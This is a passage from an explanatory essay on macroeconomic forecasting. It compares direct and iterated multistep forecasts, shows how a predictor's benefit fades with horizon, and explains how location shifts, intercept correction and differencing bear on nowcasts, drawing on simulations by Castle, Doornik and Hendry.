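yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₂ + shockₜ

Someone who fits a model with one lag will find no connection between one quarter and the next, so the iterated forecast equals the average at every horizon. A direct regression two quarters ahead gives the coefficient of 0.5 and explains a quarter of the variation. Adding a second lag to the one-quarter model would also solve the problem.

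The two-quarter example also helps reconcile two theoretical results that seem to conflict. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, argue that with linear predictors neither direct nor iterated forecasting has an inherent bias relative to the other, because some one-step model, once iterated, will always match the best direct one. They prove this for two lags and two steps. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, point out that iterated forecasts are prone to bias when the one-period model is wrong. Both can be true, because a suitable one-step model may exist even if the usual estimation method doesn't find it. In the example, a one-lag coefficient of 0.71 would give the right forecast after two steps, since 0.71² is about 0.5. But least squares gives the coefficient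 that best predicts the next quarter, which is zero.

With enough lags and a long enough history, the difference between local projections and VARs disappears. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, show this for estimates of the effects of shocks. They find that even with a moderate number of lags, the two methods' large-sample targets are very close at horizons no longer than the number of lags.

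Theory can't determine whether efficiency or robustness matters more in a real data set. Marcellino and colleagues compared direct and iterated forecasts on 170 monthly American series covering 1959 to 2002, with forecasts from 1979 onwards. In models with 12 lags, the MSFE of the direct forecasts was on average 1% higher than that of the iterated ones three months ahead, 3% higher at 12 months and 10% higher at 24 months. When they added a second series as a predictor, which doubled the number of coefficients on past data, the average gap at 24 months was 16%. The 10% and 16% averages come from different samples of series, but the pattern is what one would expect if estimation error was the main reason the direct forecasts were less accurate.

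Prices, wages and money were an exception. With only four lags, direct forecasts of these series had an MSFE 13% lower than iterated ones at 12 months. With 12 lags the average advantage vanished, which suggests that four lags had been too few. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2010) later confirmed on the same 170 series that iterated forecasts did best among methods using only a series' own past, particularly at long horizons. It also showed how to iterate with a large data set, by reducing it to five factors and forecasting those.

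All this applies to linear models. Green and colleagues found that with nonlinear models, either method can have the lower bias, depending on the data. In their test of small neural networks on a standard data set, the iterated forecasts had lower errors on average but varied more between training runs.

### What the target's own past already contains

Comparing a forecast with one that assumes constant growth overstates what a predictor contributes, because the target's own history may contain some of the same information. Hendry notes that a variable's own lags may capture the past causes of its movements. If high orders raised output last quarter, last quarter's growth is already a rough measure of orders.

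In the example, the size of the overlap can be calculated with a Kalman filter that uses y as the only series. A forecaster who knows the whole history of y, including the current quarter, but has no data on x can reduce the one-quarter-ahead MSFE from 2 to 1.80. Knowing today's x reduces it to 1.64. The history of y therefore achieves 0.20 of the 0.36 reduction possible with x, or 56%, and this proportion is the same at every horizon. Four quarters ahead, using x would lower the MSFE of a good autoregression by less than 0.008.

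But GDP is published late, so a forecaster may have x for the current quarter and y only up to the previous one. The history of y then supplies just 20% of what x offers. Much of a predictor's advantage over an autoregression therefore comes from its earlier publication. The overlap between x and the history of y differs from one target to another, and *Measuring the Advantages of Multivariate vs. Univariate Forecasts* (Peña and Sánchez, 2007) provides a way to estimate it before building a full model.

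### When more information can hurt

None of this means that extra data are harmful in themselves. The forecast with the lowest possible MSFE is the conditional expectation, the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Someone who learns an additional fact can always ignore it, so the best forecast with that fact can't have a higher expected error than the best one without it. The exact relationship is

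MSFE without the extra data − MSFE with them = average squared difference between the two forecasts

The saving is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so it can't be negative. One quarter ahead in the example, the forecasts are 0 and 0.6x, and their average squared difference is 0.36, the saving in the table. By the same formula, a variable can't improve the forecasts much if adding it hardly changes them.

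The result holds on average, not in every quarter, and only if the forecaster knows how the variables are related. With known relationships in a stable economy, a thousand extra predictors would be at worst useless for a forecast a year ahead. In a stable economy, extra variables raise the expected error of that forecast only if the forecaster estimates their coefficients poorly or misuses them, for example by assuming that x will stay at its current value.

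### Predictors that lead, and predictors that last

The decay in the example depends on x moving at the same time as the target. Some series move earlier. Suppose that growth depends on a predictor z from a year before:

yₜ₊₄ = zₜ + noiseₜ₊₄

If z and the noise each have a variance of 1, the MSFE is 1 at every horizon up to four quarters, the same as for a nowcast. A five-quarter forecast requires next quarter's z, and if z keeps 0.6 of its value each quarter, the MSFE rises to 1.64.

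In this case today's z adds nothing to the nowcast, because its value from a year ago already contains all the information z has about current growth. A predictor can therefore be useless for the current quarter and the best one available for next year. Someone who chooses variables by how well they improve a nowcast, then uses the same ones for longer forecasts, would miss such a predictor. Direct regression lets the forecaster choose variables separately at each horizon, which is a better reason to use it than that it avoids having to forecast x.

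A weak leading predictor can beat a strong one that moves with the target. Four quarters ahead, x explains only 0.8% of the variation in y, so a series that explained 5% would explain about six times as much. Even after allowing for the estimation error in the table, a leading series needs to explain only a little over 1% to improve the forecast. But such a weak relationship is hard to detect in 100 observations, and theory doesn't show which real indicators meet that threshold.

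The other exception is a predictor that changes slowly. The next table repeats the calculation for different degrees of persistence, again with true coefficients and a benchmark MSFE of 2.

| Share of x remaining after a quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
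| 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.56 |

With a persistence of 0.95, current data remove a third of the squared error a year ahead. But when x moves slowly, the target's own past also contains more information about it. Even if y is published a quarter late, its history now provides 69% of the error reduction that x does, compared with 20% when the persistence was 0.6. Four quarters ahead, an ideal autoregression would have an MSFE of 1.54, so adding x would lower it by 13% instead of a third.

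Quarterly GDP growth is also too erratic for a slow-moving predictor to explain most of it. An interest rate or the unemployment rate may change little over a year, but it can account only for the slow-moving part of growth. A predictor's persistence is most useful when the target also moves slowly, as the unemployment rate does.

### How far a better nowcast carries forward

Large data sets might still help longer forecasts indirectly, by improving the estimate of x's current value, which in practice nobody observes exactly. Suppose a few predictors give an estimate with an error variance of 0.5, and many more predictors reduce this to 0.1. The MSFE of the nowcast falls by 0.4. This improvement is multiplied by 0.36 for each quarter further ahead, so it is 0.144 at one quarter, 0.052 at two and 0.007 at four.

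In Hendry's breakdown of forecast errors, a mistake about the starting point is likewise multiplied by the model's dynamic coefficients once for each period ahead. As the horizon lengthens, the effect of new data on the forecast fades more slowly than the gain in accuracy. If new data raise the estimate of today's x by one point, the forecast for a year ahead rises by 0.13 points. Published forecasts will therefore visibly respond to current news, but on average those responses will barely improve them.

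This conclusion applies to growth rates. For the level of GDP, a better starting point remains useful however far ahead the forecast goes. If output is already 1% lower than a forecaster believes, and later growth is unaffected, every future level in the forecast will be 1% too high.

Suppose that quarterly growth is independent over time with a variance of 1. Knowing the current quarter's growth then reduces the MSFE for the level of GDP by 1 at every horizon, but the relative gain falls as uncertainty about later quarters accumulates. The MSFE drops from 2 to 1 at one quarter ahead and from 5 to 4 at four quarters. The forecast of the level a year ahead therefore improves by 20%, even though the same information does not improve a forecast of growth in that quarter. Hendry warns that the ranking of forecasting methods several periods ahead can also depend on whether the researcher scores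 levels or changes. Because tax revenue depends on the level of output, a good nowcast is more useful to a finance ministry estimating next year's revenue than the errors in quarterly growth would suggest.

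## Theory for an economy whose averages shift

In a stable economy, a forecaster who leaves out a useful predictor makes larger errors, but they still average zero. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, gives a short proof. What nobody could predict with all the relevant information, nobody can predict with part of it, so a forecast that makes the best use of partial information is less accurate but has no bias. Bias means the average error, outcome minus forecast, and it enters the MSFE as a square:

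MSFE = bias² + variance of the errors

Missing information raises the variance of forecast errors, but it doesn't explain why forecasts sometimes miss badly in the same direction for several quarters running. In February 2008 the Bank of England forecast a distinct slowdown in British growth, and output then fell at an annual rate of about 9%. Hendry shows that forecasts of US GDP from a simple autoregression kept pointing upwards while output was falling sharply.

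Since the late 1990s, Hendry and co-authors including Clements, Castle and Mizon have argued that the main cause of such failures is the location shift, a sudden change in the long-run average of a series. Unlike an outlier, which is a single extreme value from an unchanged distribution, a location shift makes most new values look extreme by the old standard. Hendry thinks this explains why, during the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several events in a row that were many standard deviations from the past average.

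Forecasts from most models, including ordinary regressions, autoregressions, VARs and most factor models, return to an average estimated from past data. If the economy's average shifts, each new forecast still heads back towards the old average, and the errors keep the same sign until someone changes the model or the economy returns to it.

### A predictor whose average jumps

Suppose y equals x plus noise, and the average of x jumps from 2 to 6. Both x and the noise have a variance of 1 around their averages. The table shows the result in the quarter of the jump.

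| What the forecaster does about x | Average forecast of y | Bias | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes it | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecasts it at 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Forecasts it at its old average | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Leaves it out | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Observing x reduces the MSFE from 2 to 1 before the jump and from 18 to 1 in the quarter of the jump. A nowcaster who has the current figure for x gets this larger benefit without predicting the jump, which a forecaster would have to do. Location shifts therefore give extra variables a second advantage at horizon zero, in addition to the one they have in a stable economy, where their benefit decays as the horizon lengthens.

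A longer horizon also leaves more time for a shift. If the chance of a shift is 2% each quarter, the chance of at least one before the target quarter is 2% at horizon one and 8% at horizon four.

Guessing at jumps is risky. If x is at 2 and might jump to 6, a forecaster who predicts 5 has a bias of −3 and an MSFE of 11 when x stays at 2. Predicting 5 rather than 2 lowers the expected MSFE only if the probability of the jump is above three in eight. A forecaster who puts that probability at one in ten should forecast 2.4, and would still miss by 3.6 on average if the jump happened.

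### When outside predictors must be forecast

Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, analyse a more general version. An open model takes some of its predictors from outside, such as commodity prices, exchange rates or the output of trading partners, and someone has to forecast those separately. With one target and one outside predictor, the equation is

yₜ = c + a yₜ₋₁ + b xₜ + shockₜ

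If m is the average of x, the average of y is (c + bm) / (1 − a). In the static example, c and a are zero and b is 1.

Hendry and Mizon let all the coefficients and averages change just after the forecaster has made the forecast, then split the error into its sources. There are eleven if the forecaster leaves x out. If the forecaster includes x and has to forecast it, nine new sources replace the one for the omitted variable, which makes nineteen. Three of the nine are interactions between the others. The remaining six are:

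| Source of error | Effect |
|---|---|
| The average of x shifts | Bias |
| Forecasts of x are wrong on average | Bias |
| Forecasts of x miss at random | Variance |
| The effect of x on y changes | Variance |
| The estimated average of x is inaccurate | Variance |
| The estimated effect of x on y is inaccurate | Variance |

A change in the effect of x can also move the average of y, but the analysis counts that as a separate source.

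In the static example with x forecast at 5, the shift in the average of y contributes 4 to the bias. The shift in the average of x contributes −4, because an equation that includes x would have accounted for it if x had been known. The forecast of x is 1 too low, which contributes 1, so the total bias is 1.

Forecasts of x don't have to be very good to reduce the bias, but they must be closer to the new average than the old average is. If the average rises from 2 to 6, a forecast of 3 is still far too low, but it lowers the bias from 4 to 3. A forecast of 1 raises it to 5.

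If the average of x hasn't moved, even accurate forecasts of x do no more to prevent failure than leaving x out. Forecasts can still fail, because a change elsewhere in the equation may move the average of y. In *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon (2012) simulate a case where c is 0, b is 1 and the average of x stays at 10. When a falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the average of y falls from 50 to about 17.

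Suppose y is at its old average of 50 when this happens. A forecaster who uses the equation that held until then, and knows every future value of x, predicts 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50. The outcome averages 0.4 × 50 + 10 = 30. A forecaster who ignores x and predicts the old average also gets 50, so both miss by 20 on average.

The same fall in a does little harm if x averages zero, because y then averages zero before and after the fall. In another of their simulations, x averaged 10, the forecaster left it out, a halved and c rose from 10 to 50. Almost everything about the model was wrong, but the forecasts stayed on track because y averaged 100 before and after the change.

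These results also hold for forecasts several quarters ahead. The bias grows with the horizon because y has more time to move towards its new average. In the example where a falls to 0.4, the bias is 20 one quarter ahead, 28 two quarters ahead and 32 four quarters ahead.

### Why a factor model can miss by as much as an autoregression

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2013), in *Forecasting by factors, by variables, by both or neither?*, find that a factor model doesn't generally cope better with a shift than an autoregression, even though it draws on far more data. In their set-up, next quarter's growth depends on this quarter's growth and this quarter's factors, and the averages shift just after the forecast. They split the factor model's error into eleven sources, including errors in the flash estimate of growth, errors in the estimated factors and the omission of minor factors.

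Apart from errors in measuring current growth and the factors, both models have the same bias:

bias ≈ (1 − a) × shift in average growth − b × shift in the factors' average

Here a is the share of growth's deviation from average that carries over to the next quarter, and b is the effect of the factors. Suppose a is 0.5 and average growth falls from 2% to zero, while the factors' average stays the same. Both models then overestimate growth by one percentage point in the first quarter. The bias is the same whether a model includes all the right factors, some of them or none.

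The two models are equally biased only when the factors in the forecast contain no sign of the shift, as here, where they predate it. Suppose instead that b is 1 and that the average of a single factor rises from 0 to 1 one quarter before average growth rises from 2% to 4%. By the same algebra, the factor model has no bias in the first quarter of higher growth, while the autoregression misses by one percentage point.

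A large data set can also bring in shifts unrelated to the target. Principal components give some weight even to series unrelated to growth, so a jump in one of those series moves the estimated factor. Selecting individual variables carries a similar risk. In the authors' tests on US data, the most extreme errors came mainly from models that had selected the monetary base, which doubled in the year after the financial crisis.

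### How much of forecast error this explains

Forecast failure means that forecasts are much worse than the model's past fit suggested. A variable that was missing all along has already worsened that fit, so its absence can hardly cause failure in this sense. The claim about missing information is therefore true partly by definition. Ordinary errors also raise the MSFE, and Hendry and Mizon agree that omitting a relevant variable increases the variance of those errors.

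In the static example, leaving x out of a nowcast adds 1 to the MSFE in every normal quarter. An unobserved jump of 4 adds a further 16, but if it happens once in 50 quarters and someone corrects the forecast immediately afterwards, it adds only 0.32 on average. If the bias lasts four quarters, the average rises to 1.28. Whether the omitted variable or the shifts do more harm to a nowcast therefore depends on how large and frequent the shifts are, and on how quickly people react. In a forecast a year ahead, leaving out a predictor that fades quickly adds almost nothing to the MSFE in normal times, so shifts can easily be the larger source of error.

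Hendry tested British GDP growth since the 1950s for sudden shifts in its average and found many. Most of them coincided with major changes in economic policy, such as Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The test was strict enough that chance alone should produce at most about one shift in 150 observations. But a deep recession can also be an unusually large shock that fades, which is closer to how the New York Fed's model represents it. For the first few quarters, it can be hard to tell such a shock from a shift in the average.

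The most important exception is a variable that signals a shift in advance. Castle and colleagues, in their 2013 overview of nowcasting, say that having less information does not in itself cause major problems "unless it is information about otherwise unanticipated shifts". A government may announce a change in value-added tax beforehand, for example, and building permits or credit conditions might warn of other shifts. If such a series had shown in advance that x would jump to 6, the bias in the static example would have been zero even in a forecast.

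If a variable explains past shifts but moves at the same time as the target, it will improve a forecast only if someone can predict the variable's own shift. It may well improve a nowcast, though. Castle, Clements and Hendry describe earlier work on predicting breaks as "somewhat pessimistic", because little information is available when a shift occurs. Under the theory, a large data set could still contain useful warning signs, but only tests on real data can show how common they are.

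### Correcting a forecast after the shift

Once a shift appears in the data, a forecaster can respond to it without knowing its cause. The simplest remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. In the static example, a forecaster who left x out and forecast 4 too low would raise the next forecast from 2 to 6.

But the latest error also contains noise, and the correction carries that noise into the next forecast. The table gives the MSFE in the quarter after the jump and in a quarter when there has been no jump.

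| Share of the latest error added | MSFE with no shift | MSFE after a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| All | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A full correction reduces the MSFE if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the usual error, which is 1.4 here. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2009), in *Nowcasting is not just Contemporaneous Forecasting*, derive the same threshold for a series that drifts over time and contains measurement error. They also recommend averaging corrected and uncorrected forecasts when the evidence for a shift is weak. Averaging helps because adding half the error, as in the middle row, removes most of the damage from a shift and raises the MSFE only slightly when there hasn't been one.

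Re-estimating the average is much slower. If a forecaster uses 100 quarters of data and the average jumped from 2 to 6 ten quarters ago, the estimated average is 2.4 and the bias is still 3.6. Using only the last ten quarters would remove the bias, but the forecaster would first have to know when the shift happened.

Another remedy is differencing, which replaces the return to a fixed average with a forecast that starts from the latest value:

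forecast = latest value + a × latest change

The next table returns to the case in which a falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average of y falls from 50 to about 17. It leaves out random shocks. All the forecasts are for one quarter ahead, and both methods still use the old value of a, 0.8. The original model is also given the correct future values of x.

| Quarter after the change | Outcome | Original model | Error | Differenced forecast | Error |
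|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 | 16.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 |

Neither method predicts the shift. Differencing recovers quickly, even though it uses the wrong coefficient and ignores x, because its forecasts start from actual values of y, which already reflect the change. In Hendry and Mizon's simulation, which included random shocks and restored the old coefficient after five periods, differencing reduced the RMSFE over the last nine of ten forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0. With no shift, it raised the RMSFE from 0.87 to 1.0.

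They found a similar trade-off in British GDP. A differenced autoregression had about half the RMSFE of the original over the first five quarters of 2008–2009, though it had fitted the years before the crisis much less well. For Japanese exports, which fell by more than 70% in a year, Castle and colleagues report that differencing lowered the RMSFE by only about a fifth.

Differencing is less reliable further ahead, because it extrapolates the latest change. In the table's example, a forecaster using it in the first quarter after the change would predict −17 for four quarters later, when the outcome is 17. The original model would predict 42, which is closer. Assuming no further change would have been closer than either, with an error of 13. A quarter later, differencing misses by 14 and the original model by 22.

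Small models have often won forecasting competitions, but Castle, Clements and Hendry point out that most of the successful ones also adapted relatively well to shifts. Their success may therefore be due to this adaptability, and does not necessarily show that extra variables do harm. A forecast equal to the historical average, for example, is about as simple as a model can be but is highly vulnerable to a shift.

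### Why nowcasts fail too

Observing x protects a nowcast only while the relationship between x and y holds. Suppose x jumps from 2 to 6 as before, but the constant in the equation for y falls from 0 to −4 at the same time. The average of y is still 2. A nowcaster who observes x predicts 6 and has a bias of −4, while someone who ignores x has no bias.

Statistical agencies face this risk when they use surveys to fill in missing components of GDP. In July 2009 Britain's Office for National Statistics reported a 0.8% fall in second-quarter GDP, worse than any forecast. The *Financial Times*, quoted by Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, reported that the agency said its estimates were less reliable than usual because its models had "broken down" in the unpredictable economy.

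Castle and colleagues divide the error of a nowcast into four parts: a location shift, a wrongly specified model, missing information and measurement error. In their analysis, the errors from a wrongly specified model and missing information average zero, and location shifts and measurement errors are likely to be the most harmful.

Location shifts and measurement errors call for opposite responses, but a nowcaster can't tell them apart from a single observation. If the latest figure is far above the nowcast because of a location shift, the next nowcast should be higher. If the gap is a measurement error that statisticians will revise away, the nowcaster should ignore it, and differencing would double its effect.

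Castle, Fawcett and Hendry think a nowcaster can often tell a location shift from a measurement error after about two periods. By then statisticians have usually revised the suspicious figure. After a location shift, the old model's next error will also be large, whereas a one-off measurement error doesn't carry forward in the same way. Other current data help too, since a real shift is likely to appear in related series.

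Predictors can also stop moving together. This adds variance rather than bias. For a regression with n predictors that all average zero, Castle and colleagues give a more general form of the earlier approximation, σ² × (1 + k/T):

MSFE = σ² × [1 + (r₁ + … + rₙ) / T]

Each r is the current variance of one principal component of the predictors, divided by its variance when the nowcaster estimated the model. In a stable economy every r is 1 and the two formulas agree.

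Suppose two surveys each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference has hardly varied in the past, so the regression estimates each survey's weight imprecisely. This adds little to the forecast error while the surveys move together. If the correlation drops to zero, the ratios become about 0.5 and 20, and with 100 observations the MSFE rises from 1.02σ² to 1.21σ². Dropping one survey wouldn't necessarily help, because if it contains relevant information, leaving it out also increases the error more once the two diverge.

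In *Nowcasting from disaggregates in the face of location shifts* (2010), Castle and Hendry propose a routine for catching shifts early. Each period, the nowcaster forecasts every component series, even those whose figures will arrive in time, and compares each release with its forecast. If the releases show signs of a shift, the nowcaster switches to methods such as differencing for the series that are still missing. For example, if retail sales were far below their forecast, the nowcaster would stop assuming that consumer spending on services was close to its old average.

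## Simulations: predictors that are known against predictors that must be forecast

Researchers generate the data in a simulation, so they can rerun the same period and change only what the forecaster knows, which they can't do with a real quarter. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, gave the same models either the actual values of the predictors for the target period or forecasts of those values. Using the actual values is like nowcasting once all the period's indicators are out, and using forecasts is like forecasting one period ahead. Their main question was how strict a test to use when choosing variables, but their results also show how much less a predictor helps when its value has to be forecast.

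### When a variable earns its place

They began with a case small enough to work out by formula:

yₜ = 5 + x₁ₜ + βx₂ₜ + noiseₜ

Both predictors have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The noise also has a variance of 1. Each predictor's values are independent over time, so this period's value doesn't help forecast the next. The forecaster has to decide whether to include x₂.

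The answer depends on its noncentrality, ψ. A variable's t-value is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error, and it differs from sample to sample. The noncentrality is roughly the value around which it varies. Slides that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) presented at the Bank of England, under the same title, give the formula:

ψ² = Tβ²(1 − ρ²) / σ²

where T is the number of observations, ρ the correlation between the predictors and σ² the variance of the noise. With 50 observations, a β of 0.16 gives a noncentrality of 1 and a β of 0.65 gives 4. Four times as much data would double both.

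If the forecaster knows both predictors for the target period, the MSFEs are

with x₂: 1 + 3/T

without x₂: (1 + ψ²/T) × (1 + 2/T)

Leaving x₂ out means estimating one fewer coefficient but adds ψ²/T to the variance of the errors. The smaller model forecasts better if ψ² × (1 + 2/T) is less than 1. With 50 observations, the threshold for the noncentrality ψ is 0.98, so including a variable improves the forecast if its noncentrality exceeds about 1.

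Forecasters see only the t-value. Its square averages about 1 + ψ², because sampling error contributes 1 even when the variable is useless. A noncentrality of 1 therefore corresponds to t² = 2, or a t-value of 1.41, which is a significance level of 16%. The Akaike information criterion, a common formula for choosing between models, implies the same level when deciding whether to add one variable.

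This is much looser than the conventional 5%. A variable with a noncentrality of 2 would improve the forecast, but a 5% test drops it about half the time, and a 16% test drops it 28% of the time. However, the 16% test also keeps 16% of useless variables, or 32 out of 200. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a survey of the field, also recommends 10% to 16% (*Forecasting* (2020)), though it relies on work by the same team.

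The rule applies to one period ahead. As Hendry showed for the simplest autoregression, the bar rises with the horizon.

### The same variable, known and unknown

Castle, Doornik and Hendry then let the average of x₂ jump by 4. The table gives the MSFE without x₂ divided by the MSFE with it, for 50 observations. A ratio above 1 means that including x₂ lowers the MSFE.

| What the forecaster uses for the predictors | When x₂ jumps | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 4 |
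|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | Never | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Actual values | In the target period | 0.71 | 1.01 | 5.58 |
| Past averages | In the target period | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latest values | In the target period | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Past averages | One period earlier | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Latest values | One period earlier | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.08 |

Leaving out the strong predictor, x₂ (last column), raises the MSFE by 30% in normal times. When the average of x₂ jumps, the nowcast without it misses by another 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 on average, and its MSFE rises to about 8.2, compared with about 1.5 when x₂ is in the model.

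If the forecaster has to use past averages, leaving x₂ out makes no difference. This is partly because a least-squares regression with a constant always passes through the averages of its data. Given the predictors' past averages, it forecasts the past average of y, whichever predictors it contains. The ratio would therefore be 1.00 for any omitted variable, however strong. Both forecasts are also poor, with an MSFE of around 10 after the jump.

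The set-up makes the predictors as hard to forecast as possible. Since they have no memory, no forecast is better than the past average until a shift appears in the data. Using the latest values instead would add noise and gain almost nothing from x₂ in the period of the jump. One period later, the latest value of x₂ contains the jump, and leaving x₂ out doubles the MSFE.

### Fifteen predictors with memory

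The larger simulation has 15 predictors, of which 10, 6 or 3 affect the target. Each follows

xₜ = 2 + 0.75xₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

so its long-run average is 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8, and today's value does help to predict the next one. In the 2018 version the target was

yₜ = 5 + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + β₁₅x₁₅ₜ + noiseₜ

where β is zero for the irrelevant predictors.

A break changes the 2, the 0.75 or both for two periods, and then the old values return. The table shows how each kind of break affects a predictor's average.

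| Equation during the break | Before | First period | Second period | Period after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 + 0.75xₜ₋₁ | 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| −0.3 + 0.95xₜ₋₁ | 8 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| −0.3 + 0.05xₜ₋₁ | 8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 + 0.05xₜ₋₁ | 8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 + 0.95xₜ₋₁ | 8 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.3 |

Castle, Doornik and Hendry applied these breaks to the relevant predictors, the irrelevant ones or all of them. An automatic routine chose the variables, at significance levels from 0.1% to 32%. The models used one of six sources for the predictors' future values: their true values, their past averages, an autoregression for each predictor, its latest value, its latest value plus its latest change, or Cardt, an automatic method for forecasting single series. The benchmark was an autoregression for the target alone.

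The next table gives the MSFE of forecasts made just before the largest break, which lowers the average from 8 to 0.1 and here affects only the relevant predictors. The routine selected variables at the 10% level.

| Method | 10 relevant | 6 relevant | 3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for the target | 54.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| Predictors at past averages | 54.5 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Predictors forecast by autoregressions | 54.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
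| Predictors at latest values | 54.6 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Actual values of the predictors | 16.4 | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Every method that has to forecast the predictors fails as badly as the autoregression. The predictors now depend on their own past values, but those values don't help to forecast a break that hasn't started.

The nowcasts also lose accuracy, mainly because the routine misses relevant variables. It kept 92% of them when there were three strong ones, but only 30% when there were ten weak ones. With the ten weak ones, keeping all 15 variables lowered the MSFE from 16.4 to 11.4.

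In this very large break, the predictors fall by about five of their usual standard deviations if the shocks have a variance of 1, as in the 2018 version. But the contrast between known and forecast predictors doesn't depend on this break. Averaged over all five breaks, using the predictors' actual values cut the MSFE by 48% with ten relevant predictors, 63% with six and 71% with three. With autoregressive forecasts of the predictors, the MSFE stayed within 2% of the benchmark in all three cases.

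Without a break, knowing the predictors' actual values helps much less and sometimes hurts. With three relevant predictors, the selected models had an MSFE 13% below the autoregression's when they used actual values and 3% below it when they used forecasts. With ten weak predictors, their MSFE was 16% above the autoregression's with actual values and 9% above it with forecasts. This is probably because forecasts of the predictors vary less than the actual values, so they magnify errors in the coefficients less. A model with exactly the right variables did better, with an MSFE 18% below the autoregression's when it used actual values and 8% below it when it used forecasts.

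Most of the nowcaster's gain in this simulation therefore comes from breaks, and the simulation puts one in the period being forecast. Real breaks are rarer. With six relevant predictors, if breaks of this average size hit one quarter in 50, using actual values rather than forecasts of the predictors would lower the long-run MSFE by about 0.24 through those quarters and by about 0.01 through all the normal ones. Even rare breaks could therefore account for most of the gain, provided they are as large as the simulated ones.

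The 2018 version used different breaks and less persistent predictors and led to the same conclusion. When the constants in the equations of eight relevant predictors jumped by 4, a model with the right variables had a mean squared forecast error of 1.6 using the predictors' actual values and 17.6 using their past averages. Across the experiments, Castle, Doornik and Hendry found that knowing both the right variables and their future values always gave the best result. Among the other methods, knowing only the right variables was best in only 4 of 14 cases.

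### One period later

Once the break has started, the predictors contain information about it, so forecasting them becomes worthwhile. These MSFEs are for forecasts of the second period of the same large break, made after the first period.

| Method | 10 relevant | 6 relevant | 3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for the target | 50.4 | 43.2 | 39.7 |
| Predictors at past averages | 60.2 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
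| Predictors forecast by autoregressions | 18.3 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Predictors at latest values | 11.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Actual values of the predictors | 10.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

Assuming that each predictor stays at its current value works nearly as well as knowing its future values. The assumption works well for this break because the predictors drop almost all the way at once and then barely move. When only the constant falls, the predictors keep declining, from 5.7 to 4.0, and adding the latest change to the current value works better.

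Only part of the improvement comes from having extra variables. When all 15 predictors had breaks, the models that used latest values for the predictors had an MSFE 52% to 64% below the autoregression's, averaged over the five breaks. A forecast that just repeated the target's latest value had an MSFE 34% to 42% below the autoregression's. In the following period, when the predictors' equations had returned to normal, this forecast beat the models that used autoregressions or latest values for the predictors.

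### Further than one period ahead

All these forecasts are for a single period ahead, so the simulation doesn't directly test forecasts for next year. The stable-economy formula gives some idea of how much less a predictor helps further ahead. With a persistence of 0.75, a predictor that must be forecast keeps 56% of its error reduction relative to a constant forecast at one period ahead, 32% at two periods and 10% at four.

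The design may also put large data sets at a disadvantage. In the 2018 version the predictors' shocks are independent of each other, so unlike real economic series they have no common factor to extract. On the other hand, the simulated nowcaster has every predictor on time and without measurement error. Nobody seems to have published a comparable simulation with factors, or one with forecasts several periods ahead.

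The simulation isolates the effect of information, because each comparison uses the same data and candidate variables and changes only what the forecaster knows about the predictors. Finding out how often real economies shift like this requires historical data.

### Irrelevant variables that shift

Including a predictor whose value is known can also make forecasts worse. In the small calculated case, suppose x₂ has no effect on y. Its estimated coefficient will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 0.16 with 50 observations. In normal times this raises the MSFE by only 2%. If the average of x₂ then jumps by 4, the coefficient error typically shifts the forecast by 0.16 × 4 ≈ 0.65, and including x₂ raises the MSFE by 41%.

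The loss of forecast accuracy grows with the number of irrelevant variables. The table gives the MSFE just before the largest break when the break affects only the irrelevant predictors, so the target behaves as usual.

| Method | 5 irrelevant | 9 irrelevant | 12 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for the target | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| Selected predictors, forecast by autoregressions | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
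| Selected predictors, actual values | 3.19 | 4.44 | 5.20 |
| All 15 predictors, actual values | 6.71 | 10.46 | 13.46 |

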